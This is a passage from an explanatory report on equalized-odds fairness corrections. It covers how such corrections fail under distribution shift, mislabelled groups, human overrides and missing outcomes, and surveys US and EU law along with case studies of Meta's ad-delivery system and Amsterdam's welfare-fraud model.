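The guarantee also assumes that nobody changes the scores. When base rates change, calibrated scores become inaccurate, and a vendor may well update them. Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, the right update is

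new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

If group B's base rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.5. A lender that kept its old threshold of 0.6 would refuse the applicants who had scored 0.7. Group B's true and false positive rates would both fall, and the vendor's improvement would have undone the correction.

### Shifts that break the guarantee

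Asiaee and Aryan mention changing economic conditions as a possible cause of shifting base rates, but a recession can easily break their assumption. Suppose that 200 of group B's 500 creditworthy applicants, at random, will now lose their jobs and default. They look like creditworthy applicants, so the corrected lender approves 70 per cent of them, or 140 people. It was already approving 100 defaulters, so it now approves 240 out of 700, and group B's false positive rate rises from 20 to 34 per cent. Group A's stays at 20 per cent. Group B's base rate has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent, as in the previous example, but equalized odds no longer holds.

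The lender could not detect this from its applications. It still approves 45 per cent of each group, and the applicants' features have not changed. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new base rates before any outcomes arrive. One of their estimators amounts to

new base rate = (new approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If group B's approval rate falls to 35 per cent and the error rates are unchanged, the formula correctly gives a base rate of 30 per cent. In the recession example, it gives 50 per cent, which would suggest that nothing has changed.

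Real shifts often change several things at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 American sites, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The accuracy gap between age groups rose from about 1 to 13 percentage points. The Colombian patients were older and had different skin conditions, and their images differed even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and diagnosis, so none of the requirements for fairness to carry over was met.

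In their second case, the researchers took a model that predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days and moved it from general units to specialized heart units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both places, but for patients aged 45 to 64 the model was relatively inaccurate in the general units and relatively accurate in the heart units. A correction fitted in the general units to help these patients could therefore add to their advantage in the heart units.

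Making a model fairer at one hospital may not make it fairer, on average, at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models and compared their error-rate gaps at the training site with those elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, models that were fairer at the training site tended to be less fair at new sites. The researchers used training-based methods, so the study does not test post-processing directly, but group-specific thresholds also depend on the site where they were fitted.

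A model's fairness can also change while the model stays in the same setting. For *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues built three models to predict surgical complications from 2013 data and tracked their performance on almost 1.6 million operations at American veterans' hospitals from 2014 to 2023. The difference between women's and men's false positive rates widened in all three. When the researchers updated the models to suit the whole population, the gap returned to near its original size in one, shrank partway in another and hardly changed in the third. These research models had no fairness correction, but a correction applied in 2013 would have been based on a pattern of errors that later changed.

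*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes a case from property taxation, with a different measure of fairness. Officials in Cook County, Illinois, reassess homes every three years, and in 2017 they were overvaluing cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighborhoods then nearly doubled in five years, while those in the most expensive rose by about a quarter. These price changes reduced the unfairness by almost a fifth while the 2017 assessments were still in force. A new machine-learning model came into use in 2023, just as the boom stalled, and set values too high in the neighborhoods where prices had risen fastest. In Chicago, where prices in such neighborhoods kept rising, the same model set values there too low. Liu concludes that organizations should time fairness checks by movements in the market rather than on a fixed schedule.

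A deployer that watches only overall accuracy can miss changes in fairness. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* found that fairness between racial groups varied across American hospitals in a different pattern from accuracy and calibration.

### Missing, guessed and wrong group labels

To fit the correction, a lender needs to know which group its past applicants belonged to, and its records may be wrong. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked when the method still helps. In their setting, the labels contain mistakes while the engineer fits the correction, but the organization knows each new person's true group. They proved that neither error-rate gap can get wider under two conditions:

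- Among people with the same true outcome and the same true group, those with wrong labels get the same decisions from the original model as those with correct labels.
- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100 per cent, and neither share is 100 per cent.

Random errors in the group labels mix the two groups together, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one and the correction is too weak. The table shows the effect on the invented lender when the same share of labels is wrong in both groups.

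| Wrong labels | Gap left in each error rate | Group A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 75.0% |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 76.8% |
| 20% | 3.6 points | 78.6% |
| 40% | 7.7 points | 82.7% |
| 50% | 10 points | 85.0% |

When half the group labels are wrong, they contain no information about the groups, and the method does not change the model. When 20 per cent are wrong, it still removes nearly two-thirds of the gap. However, a lender that tested the correction on the same mislabeled records would find no gap.

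The first condition is harder to meet. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that it may hold when a lender infers race from surnames and predicts creditworthiness from income. It is more doubtful when the lender infers race from postal codes, since a postal code may also affect the credit score. In one experiment, they changed the group labels only for people the model had misclassified. On census income data, even a moderate number of these label errors made the corrected model far more biased than the original.

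The proof does not cover group labels that are still wrong when the lender makes its decisions. If 20 per cent are wrong at both stages, the invented lender's remaining gap is 5.8 points instead of 3.6. Some members of group B are mislabelled as group A, and some of them lose approvals to the random cancellations meant for group A. As a result, the lender approves slightly fewer creditworthy people in group B than it did before the correction.

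The group label is often missing. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the recruitment service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, and found that 24 per cent of its records lacked the person's gender. The standard method provides no rule for people whose group is unknown, so the deployer has to choose one.

### Staff who overrule the model

Equalized odds applies to the model's labels, but it is the final decision that affects people. If staff reverse some recommendations, the final decisions can have quite different error rates from the labels. Suppose loan officers reverse one in ten of the corrected lender's decisions at random in both groups. The true positive rate drops from 0.7 to 0.66 and the false positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.26, but both remain equal across groups. If officers instead cancel one in ten approvals in group B only,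 that group's true positive rate falls to 0.63 while group A's stays at 0.7, so the decisions no longer satisfy equalized odds.

Studies of judges suggest that it matters both how often they override an algorithm and in which cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In sentencing, race predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice, as did age, marital status and employment.

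Kentucky's bail system shows how human decisions can limit what group-specific thresholds correct. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, the state's tool from 2011 to 2013 labeled scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same level of risk. Group-specific thresholds could move the boundaries between the bands, but they could not make judges respond to the labels equally. Telling staff that the predictions are fair may not help either, since *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025), citing earlier research, notes that people depart in systematically biased ways even from predictions presented to them as fair.

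Well-meaning staff can also undo the correction. To equalize error rates, the invented lender cancels 71 of group A's approvals at random, and 63 of those applicants would have repaid. A loan officer who reads the files will see strong applications and may want to restore the approvals. If officers restored all 71 but kept the random approvals, group A's true positive rate would rise to 83 per cent. The gap with group B would then be about 13 points, wider than the 10 points before the correction.

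People are sometimes right to overrule the model. *Man and machine* also reports a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. But an organization that wants to know whether its decisions satisfy equalized odds has to record the final decision as well as the model's output. In Barcelona, staff chose the search terms, reviewed the profiles the platform returned and drew up shortlists without recording their reasons. Employers then made the final choice. A correction to the platform's output would have applied to only one of these steps.

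### Decisions that change people's prospects

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Lydia Liu and colleagues (2018) modeled how a single round of decisions, such as whether to grant loans, affects people's scores. They proved that common fairness criteria can leave a group worse off than decisions made without any fairness constraint.

Suppose, for example, that repaying a loan from the invented lender raises a person's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The table shows the average change in score per applicant.

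| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | +22.5 | +11.3 |
| Equalized odds at lowest cost | +11.3 | +11.3 |
| Equal opportunity, raising group B | +22.5 | −5.0 |

Equalized odds halves group A's gain and does nothing for group B. Equal opportunity can be worse for group B if the lender satisfies it by approving a third of that group's refused applicants at random. Most of the extra borrowers default, so the group's average score falls. The result depends on how much a default lowers a borrower's score compared with how much a repaid loan raises it.

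The correction may also change how people behave. In the compliance model from the previous section, the incentive to follow a rule grows with TPR − FPR. Equalizing the invented lender's error rates lowers that difference in group A from 0.7 to 0.5, so fewer people in group A would find it worthwhile to comply.

Equal error rates can also have good effects over time. People may leave a service that often misclassifies them, which leaves less data about their group and makes the next model worse for those who remain. Awasthi and colleagues simulated such a process and found that equalized-odds post-processing could keep the disparity from growing, even when many group labels were wrong.

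### Outcomes that nobody records

Because conditions can change after deployment, Narla recommends continuous monitoring and proposes a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). At each check, the monitor adds any amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 would add 0.04 each time and trigger an alert at the third check. A brief, small rise would not trigger one.

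In the test, the monitor flagged 9 of the 21 corrected models almost at once, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged another 5 during a later shift, all of which used the same law school data, and never flagged the other 7. Narla simulated the shift by moving each model's gap 60 per cent of the way back towards its original size, and did not observe any system in use.

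The monitor also tracked only demographic parity, which is much easier to check than equalized odds. To check demographic parity, a lender needs only its decisions and the applicants' groups. Predictive parity also requires the outcomes of approved loans. Equalized odds requires outcomes for refused applicants too, and a lender never finds out whether they would have repaid.

Before the correction, the invented lender approved 450 people in group A, of whom 400 repaid and 50 defaulted. Let u be the unknown number of creditworthy people among the 550 it refused. Then

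TPR = 400 / (400 + u)

FPR = 50 / (600 − u)

The lender knows that 89 per cent of the applicants it approved repaid, but it doesn't know how many of the 550 it rejected would have repaid. The number could be anything from 0 to 550, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 42 to 100 per cent and the false positive rate from 8 to 100 per cent. Without further evidence or assumptions, the lender cannot tell whether it satisfies equalized odds.

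Other organizations are also missing outcome data. A court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Liu could compare Cook County's assessments with market prices only for homes that sold. Barcelona Activa did not record who was missing from the platform's search results or systematically follow up on what happened after shortlisting, so Galdón-Clavell measured selection rates instead of error rates. The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but these figures cannot show whether qualified women and men had equal chances.

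One remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. The label-flipping version of the correction already does this in group A, where it gives loans to 71 refused applicants. If 13 of them repay, the lender can estimate that about 100 of the group's 550 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender learns nothing about refused applicants in group B, because the correction doesn't change their refusals. The version that mixes two thresholds provides less information, since it never approves anyone below the lower threshold.

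To learn about group B, the lender could randomly approve one in 20 of the group's refused applicants. About 20 of the resulting 28 or so loans would default. With so few outcomes, the estimated true positive rate would have a 95 per cent range of roughly 59 to 86 per cent. A larger experiment would give a better estimate, but more people would take on debts they could not repay.

Even with complete outcomes, a small lender could not quickly tell whether the correction still held. With 500 creditworthy applicants in each group and true positive rates of about 70 per cent, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six percentage points between the groups' rates. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates worst-case gaps to allow for this kind of uncertainty. The 2003 credit data counted defaults over 18 to 24 months, so a lender using the same definition would also be checking the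 fairness of decisions it made about two years earlier.

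## Have group-specific cut-offs been used in practice, and are they lawful?

The US government used group-specific cut-offs long before machine learning made them easy to compute. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers through state offices, reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) as percentiles within racial groups. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991, and the ban still limits how American employers can use a model's scores.

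### The aptitude test that ranked people within their race

The Employment Service compared each applicant only with others in the same group: black, Hispanic or everyone else. An applicant at the 80th percentile had outscored 80 per cent of their group. An employer who interviewed everyone above the 80th percentile therefore in effect applied a different raw-score cut-off to each group. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of university course notes, calls this way of scoring within-group norming and lists it among seven ways of adjusting test scores. The simplest of the seven adds a fixed number of points to the score of everyone in a group.

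The course notes also give a reason for doing this. Two groups' average test scores may differ by a full standard deviation while their average job performance differs by only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To see the effect on error rates, suppose the performance gap is 0.35 standard deviations, scores and performance follow bell curves, and the test has a correlation of 0.3 with performance in each group. A "good worker" is anyone who performs above the first group's average, and the employer sets the cut-off at that group's average score.

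| | First group | Second group, same raw cut-off | Second group, percentile cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 60% | 24% | 63% |
| Other workers who pass | 40% | 11% | 43% |
| Share of those passing who are good workers | 60% | 54% | 45% |

With one raw cut-off, good workers in the second group are much less likely to pass than good workers in the first. A percentile cut-off within each group produces demographic parity by design, since half of each group passes. In this example it also comes within about three percentage points of equalized odds, because the test predicts performance weakly. Critics of norming could point to the last row, where the second group's passes include fewer good workers than the first's.

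In 1986, the Justice Department challenged the practice as illegal discrimination against applicants whose scores it lowered relative to others. The government asked the National Academy of Sciences for an assessment, and the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) examined the test's validity and the score adjustments. The Academy's committee judged the adjustments scientifically justified because the test predicted performance only modestly and its errors fell more heavily on minority workers than on majority workers.

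The committee's argument was close to the one for equalized odds, but it did not persuade Congress. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful to adjust employment test scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban had bipartisan support and almost no opposition. Some personnel psychologists also thought the committee had distorted its science to reconcile contradictory legal demands.

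### Equal treatment and equal effects in American hiring

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, and Congress wrote them into employment law in the same 1991 act that banned adjusted scores.

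An employer whose hiring model favors one group may therefore face a disparate impact claim if it leaves the model alone, and a disparate treatment claim if it sets separate thresholds. Satisfying equalized odds does not reliably prevent even the disparate impact claim. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is a warning sign. Courts have questioned that cut-off, but it does not depend on error rates. When the invented lender's groups had base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, its corrected model approved 45 and 35 per cent of them. The second rate is 78 per cent of the first, so an employer with the same figures would fall below the four-fifths cut-off despite satisfying equalized odds exactly. When both base rates were 50 per cent, the lender's original model approved 45 per cent of each group, so it would have met the cut-off despite its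 unequal error rates.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court considered an employer that had exposed itself to one of the two claims by trying to avoid the other. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed. It held that fear of a disparate impact lawsuit did not justify discarding the results unless the city had strong evidence that it would lose.

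An equalized-odds correction creates similar plaintiffs. If the invented lender were an employer, it would cancel the job offers of 71 people in group A at random, and each of them could show that a member of group B with the same "yes" from the model would have kept the offer. It would not matter that group A was the majority, because the Supreme Court held in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025) that majority-group plaintiffs do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

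Courts have allowed some separate standards. The FBI required male trainee agents to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that fitness standards may differ by sex if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both. Because the ruling relied on physiological differences, it gives little support to separate cut-offs on a hiring score, and none to cut-offs by race.

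President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, directed federal agencies to reduce their use of disparate impact in rules and enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. Employers now face less pressure from federal agencies to reduce unequal effects, but the ban on adjusting scores still applies.

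### Credit after the 2026 rule

Lenders are subject to a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, included an "effects test" for practices that disadvantaged a group without good reason. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the test dates to 1977 and then stayed largely unchanged. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a final rule of April 22, 2026. The regulation now states that the act does not recognize disparate impact liability, according to the official summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

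The same rule restricted special purpose credit programs, the main way a lender could openly take race or sex into account. These programs let lenders offer credit to groups that would otherwise have difficulty getting it, but creditors can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The invented lender therefore could not avoid the problem by presenting its second threshold as such a program.

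The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but a court may still overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two firms that analyze lending for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in May. They argue that the statute itself allows disparate impact claims, so a regulator has no power to remove them. The National Fair Housing Alliance also warns that lenders will have less reason to look for discriminatory effects in their algorithms. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs never asked the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. According to the blog, the case is likely to reach the Supreme Court, and the regulator could well win there.

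Mortgages are an exception, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate impact claims. A plaintiff has to identify the policy that causes the disparity. Even if the lender justifies that policy, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the lender's purpose. Under the current rule, a bank could therefore have a legal reason to examine its mortgage model that no longer applies to its credit card model.

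Even a win for the plaintiffs would not make separate thresholds lawful. Their case concerns liability for unequal effects, but a lender that approves a black applicant at 600 and refuses a white applicant at 610 is deliberately treating them differently. Regulation B also restricts collecting information about protected attributes, so many lenders lack the group labels that the correction requires.

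### Can a group-aware correction be lawful?

Some legal scholars think American law leaves more room than this suggests. Pauline Kim argues that Ricci concerned people who had already taken an exam and had reason to rely on the results, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to the output of a biased model that an employer has not yet used. On this view, a developer can measure a model's effects by race, find a flaw and build a better model, just as an employer can redesign an exam before anyone takes it.

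Deborah Hellman defends some uses of race or sex in a model. A feature may predict an outcome well for one group and badly for another, and a model that includes group membership can account for the difference. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2016, when it allowed sentencing courts to consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account because including sex made the predictions more accurate. But that case concerned a defendant's right to due process, and the court did not decide whether employers or lenders could use such scores.

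Neither argument fits equalized-odds post-processing very well. The correction uses each applicant's group at the moment of decision, so it is not a redesign of the model before use. It also equalized the invented lender's error rates by adding mistakes in group A, so it did not make predictions more accurate. Kim's argument better supports methods that use group labels only during development, such as reweighting the training data or choosing the model with the smallest gap from several equally accurate ones.

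Opponents of group-aware corrections can also point to the 1991 act, which has no exception for employers who adjust scores to remove bias. A machine-learned hiring score could well count as an "employment related test", which is what the act covers. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That decision concerned universities, but it makes broad versions of the scholars' arguments less likely to succeed. In hiring, separate cut-offs by race look unlawful on the plain wording of the statute, though the arguments over model design are less settled.

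### European law and sensitive data

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A separate threshold for women or for an ethnic group is direct discrimination, which is usually unlawful even if the organization had good reasons for it. In 2011, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics.

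Unlike American law, EU law expressly permits positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. The court has set limits on it in hiring:

- In Kalanke (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented.
- In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances.
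- In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one.

A group-specific threshold applies automatically and can select someone with a lower score over someone with a higher one. If the score is a fair measure of merit, the threshold has the features that the court rejected in Kalanke and Abrahamsson. An employer might reply that the score understates one group's merit, so the lower-scoring candidate is not less qualified. The employer would need evidence of that bias and a way for staff to consider individual cases. Randomizing decisions could not provide the individual assessment that made the rule in Marschall lawful.

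The EU has been more willing to allow the use of the data that such corrections need. Its general data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers organizations that deploy high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

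This matters for post-processing because the organization correcting a model's outputs is often a customer that did not build the model. Article 4a permits the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be sufficient. The organization must limit access to the data, record its reasons and not pass the data to anyone else. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

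The deletion rule suits a developer who fits a correction once and then discards the labels. Group-specific thresholds are harder to reconcile with the rule because they require knowing every new applicant's group, and the bias returns if the organization stops using that information. A deployer could argue that correction is a continuing process and delete each label after the decision, but the text does not directly address this. Article 4a also permits only the use of data and provides no exemption from equality law, so a bank could lawfully record applicants' ethnicity to measure a gap and still break the law by closing it with separate thresholds.

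The amendments came into force in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendments also postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Article 4a itself does not require the newly included organizations to look for bias.

### Meta's system for housing advertisements

Meta adopted a group-aware correction under a legal settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, describes a June 2022 complaint alleging that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to build the correction, which it called the Variance Reduction System.

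The system compares the people who see an advertisement with its eligible audience, the users who match the advertiser's targeting criteria. For either sex or race, the gap is

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions|

An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user. If women receive 55 per cent of the eligible audience's impressions and 70 per cent of the advertisement's impressions, the variance is 15 per cent, which is the share of the advertisement's impressions that would have to move from women to men to remove the difference. Under the settlement, Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions. It had to meet the same limit for variance by race on 81 per cent of these advertisements.

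Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta's engineers did this. Advertisements compete in an automated auction each time a user reaches an advertising slot. A separate model uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to determine whether to change an advertisement's bid. It does not receive the user's sex or race. Meta estimates the racial makeup of the audience from surnames and postal codes, and gives the model only aggregate figures with random noise added to protect privacy.

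This is post-processing, since it adjusts the auction without retraining the models that rank advertisements. It is not equalized-odds post-processing, because it targets the makeup of the eligible audience and the system has no record of who would have benefited from seeing the advertisement. Timmaraju and colleagues suggest that the target resembles equal opportunity if being eligible counts as being qualified, and demographic parity if it does not.

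Withholding individual users' race and sex from the system makes it look less like disparate treatment, but the difference may be slight. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used those attributes directly. To show an advertisement to more men, the model has to use the data it does receive to identify users who resemble men. The Justice Department itself negotiated this approach.

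Outside researchers found that the system worked but made advertising more expensive. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labeling one of each pair as housing so that Meta would apply the system. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Most of the pairs that tested sex had little variance to begin with. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements, which partly assumes that the system works. The corrected advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12 per cent. These two figures do not depend on the audience estimate.

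Imana and colleagues tested a hair product advertisement that Meta would normally show mostly to black women. In four of six comparisons they found leveling down, meaning that fewer people in both groups saw the ad. They attribute this to Meta's design rather than to the goal of equal delivery, because an alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

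The settlement also left gaps that Meta could have used, though the researchers did not show that it had. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Every advertisement above the minimum size also counted equally, so Meta could have met the race target while leaving out its largest campaigns. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions.

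Meta extended the system to American employment and credit advertisements in October 2023, according to a company statement, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The settlement's targets did not cover these advertisements, and the results were much weaker. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to black users. When they labeled it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without any correction. When it agreed the targets, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that court oversight of the housing system would last until June 27, 2026.

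### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, before using it for real decisions. The model scored each application on 15 features and flagged those above 0.56 for investigation, with the same threshold for everyone. City staff left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postal codes because they could stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

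A false positive here is an applicant whom the model wrongly sends for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted each group to bear an equal share of these mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, calls its measure the false positive share:

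false positive share = wrongly flagged people / everyone in the group = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, differs from both of the rates that equalized odds equalizes. In one set of the city's results, the original model wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, the rates were 25.9 and 43.9 per cent. These figures imply that about 47 per cent of Dutch applications and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications did warrant investigation. If the city had equalized the false positive shares at those base rates, a non-Dutch applicant whose application did not warrant investigation would still have been nearly a third more likely to face one than a Dutch applicant in the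 same position.

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Engineers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This is pre-processing, so nationality affected the training but was not used in decisions about new applicants.

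On the test data, the difference almost disappeared. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. On other measures, Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and that parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, were at an even greater disadvantage.

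The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

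The choice of threshold may explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the new population, and that the city could have raised it. It found no equally simple explanation for the reversal between groups, though chance may have contributed because the pilot was small. Separate thresholds fitted to the earlier applications might also have failed, because they would have corrected a pattern of errors that did not recur in the pilot.

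Many of the people the model would have assessed had opposed it from the start. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, called for the project to end in 2022. The council considered it disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's comments, but went ahead with the project.

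The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Applications went back to caseworkers. The city's earlier analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

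## What does a passed fairness test show, and can an outsider check it?

A passed equalized-odds test shows that a model made each kind of mistake at about the same rate in each group the tester compared, on the records the tester used. Those records may not represent the people the model is later used on. After its original bias was corrected, Amsterdam's welfare model looked balanced on old applications but was biased in the opposite direction on new ones. Even when the records are representative, a model can pass and still treat people unfairly.

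### Two lenders with identical statistics

In their 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only people's true outcomes, their groups and their scores or decisions. Tests of equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious. Hardt and colleagues construct two lenders that no oblivious test can tell apart, although one profiles applicants by group and the other looks only at income.

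At both lenders, half the applicants belong to a group with A = 1 and half to a group with A = −1. Y is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. In the group with A = 1, 88 per cent would repay, compared with 12 per cent in the other group.

The profiling lender knows each applicant's financial history, X₂. This follows a bell curve centered on 1 for people who would repay and on −1 for people who would default, whatever their group. The lender also knows something that gives away the group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. Because the group helps to predict repayment, the most accurate score includes it:

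R = X₂ + A

Two applicants with the same financial history therefore get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

The income-based lender uses only income, X₃, on a scale where zero marks an even chance of repaying. Once the lender knows someone's income, the group adds no further information:

P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

Its most accurate score is R = X₃. People in the group with A = 1 score higher on average only because they earn more.

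Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of incomes so that outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution at both lenders. If each lender approves everyone who scores above zero, both have these error rates:

| | A = 1 | A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 98% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2% |

Both lenders fail equalized odds by 48 percentage points. Each can pass by setting the threshold at 1 for the group with A = 1 and at −1 for the other, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 84 per cent and a false positive rate of 16 per cent. At the profiling lender, this correction stops the decision from depending on group, because everyone now needs the same financial history. At the income-based lender, it makes the decision depend on group, because people in the richer group now need a higher income than people in the poorer one. Hardt and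 colleagues describe this as a form of "corrective discrimination".

Other statistical tests cannot distinguish the two lenders either. People with the same uncorrected score repay equally often in both groups, so the profiling lender passes a calibration test just as the income-based lender does. Even a table of all the features would not be enough to tell the lenders apart, because the constructed data fit both explanations. An auditor would also need to know what the features mean and which of them affect repayment. For example, no error rate would reveal that the score uses applicants' home language.

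Hardt and colleagues warn that meeting or failing their criterion does not conclusively prove that a model is fair or unfair. They recommend using it to find possible problems, which domain experts then need to investigate.

### Measuring the wrong outcome

An equalized-odds test also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' future health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm ranked them as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

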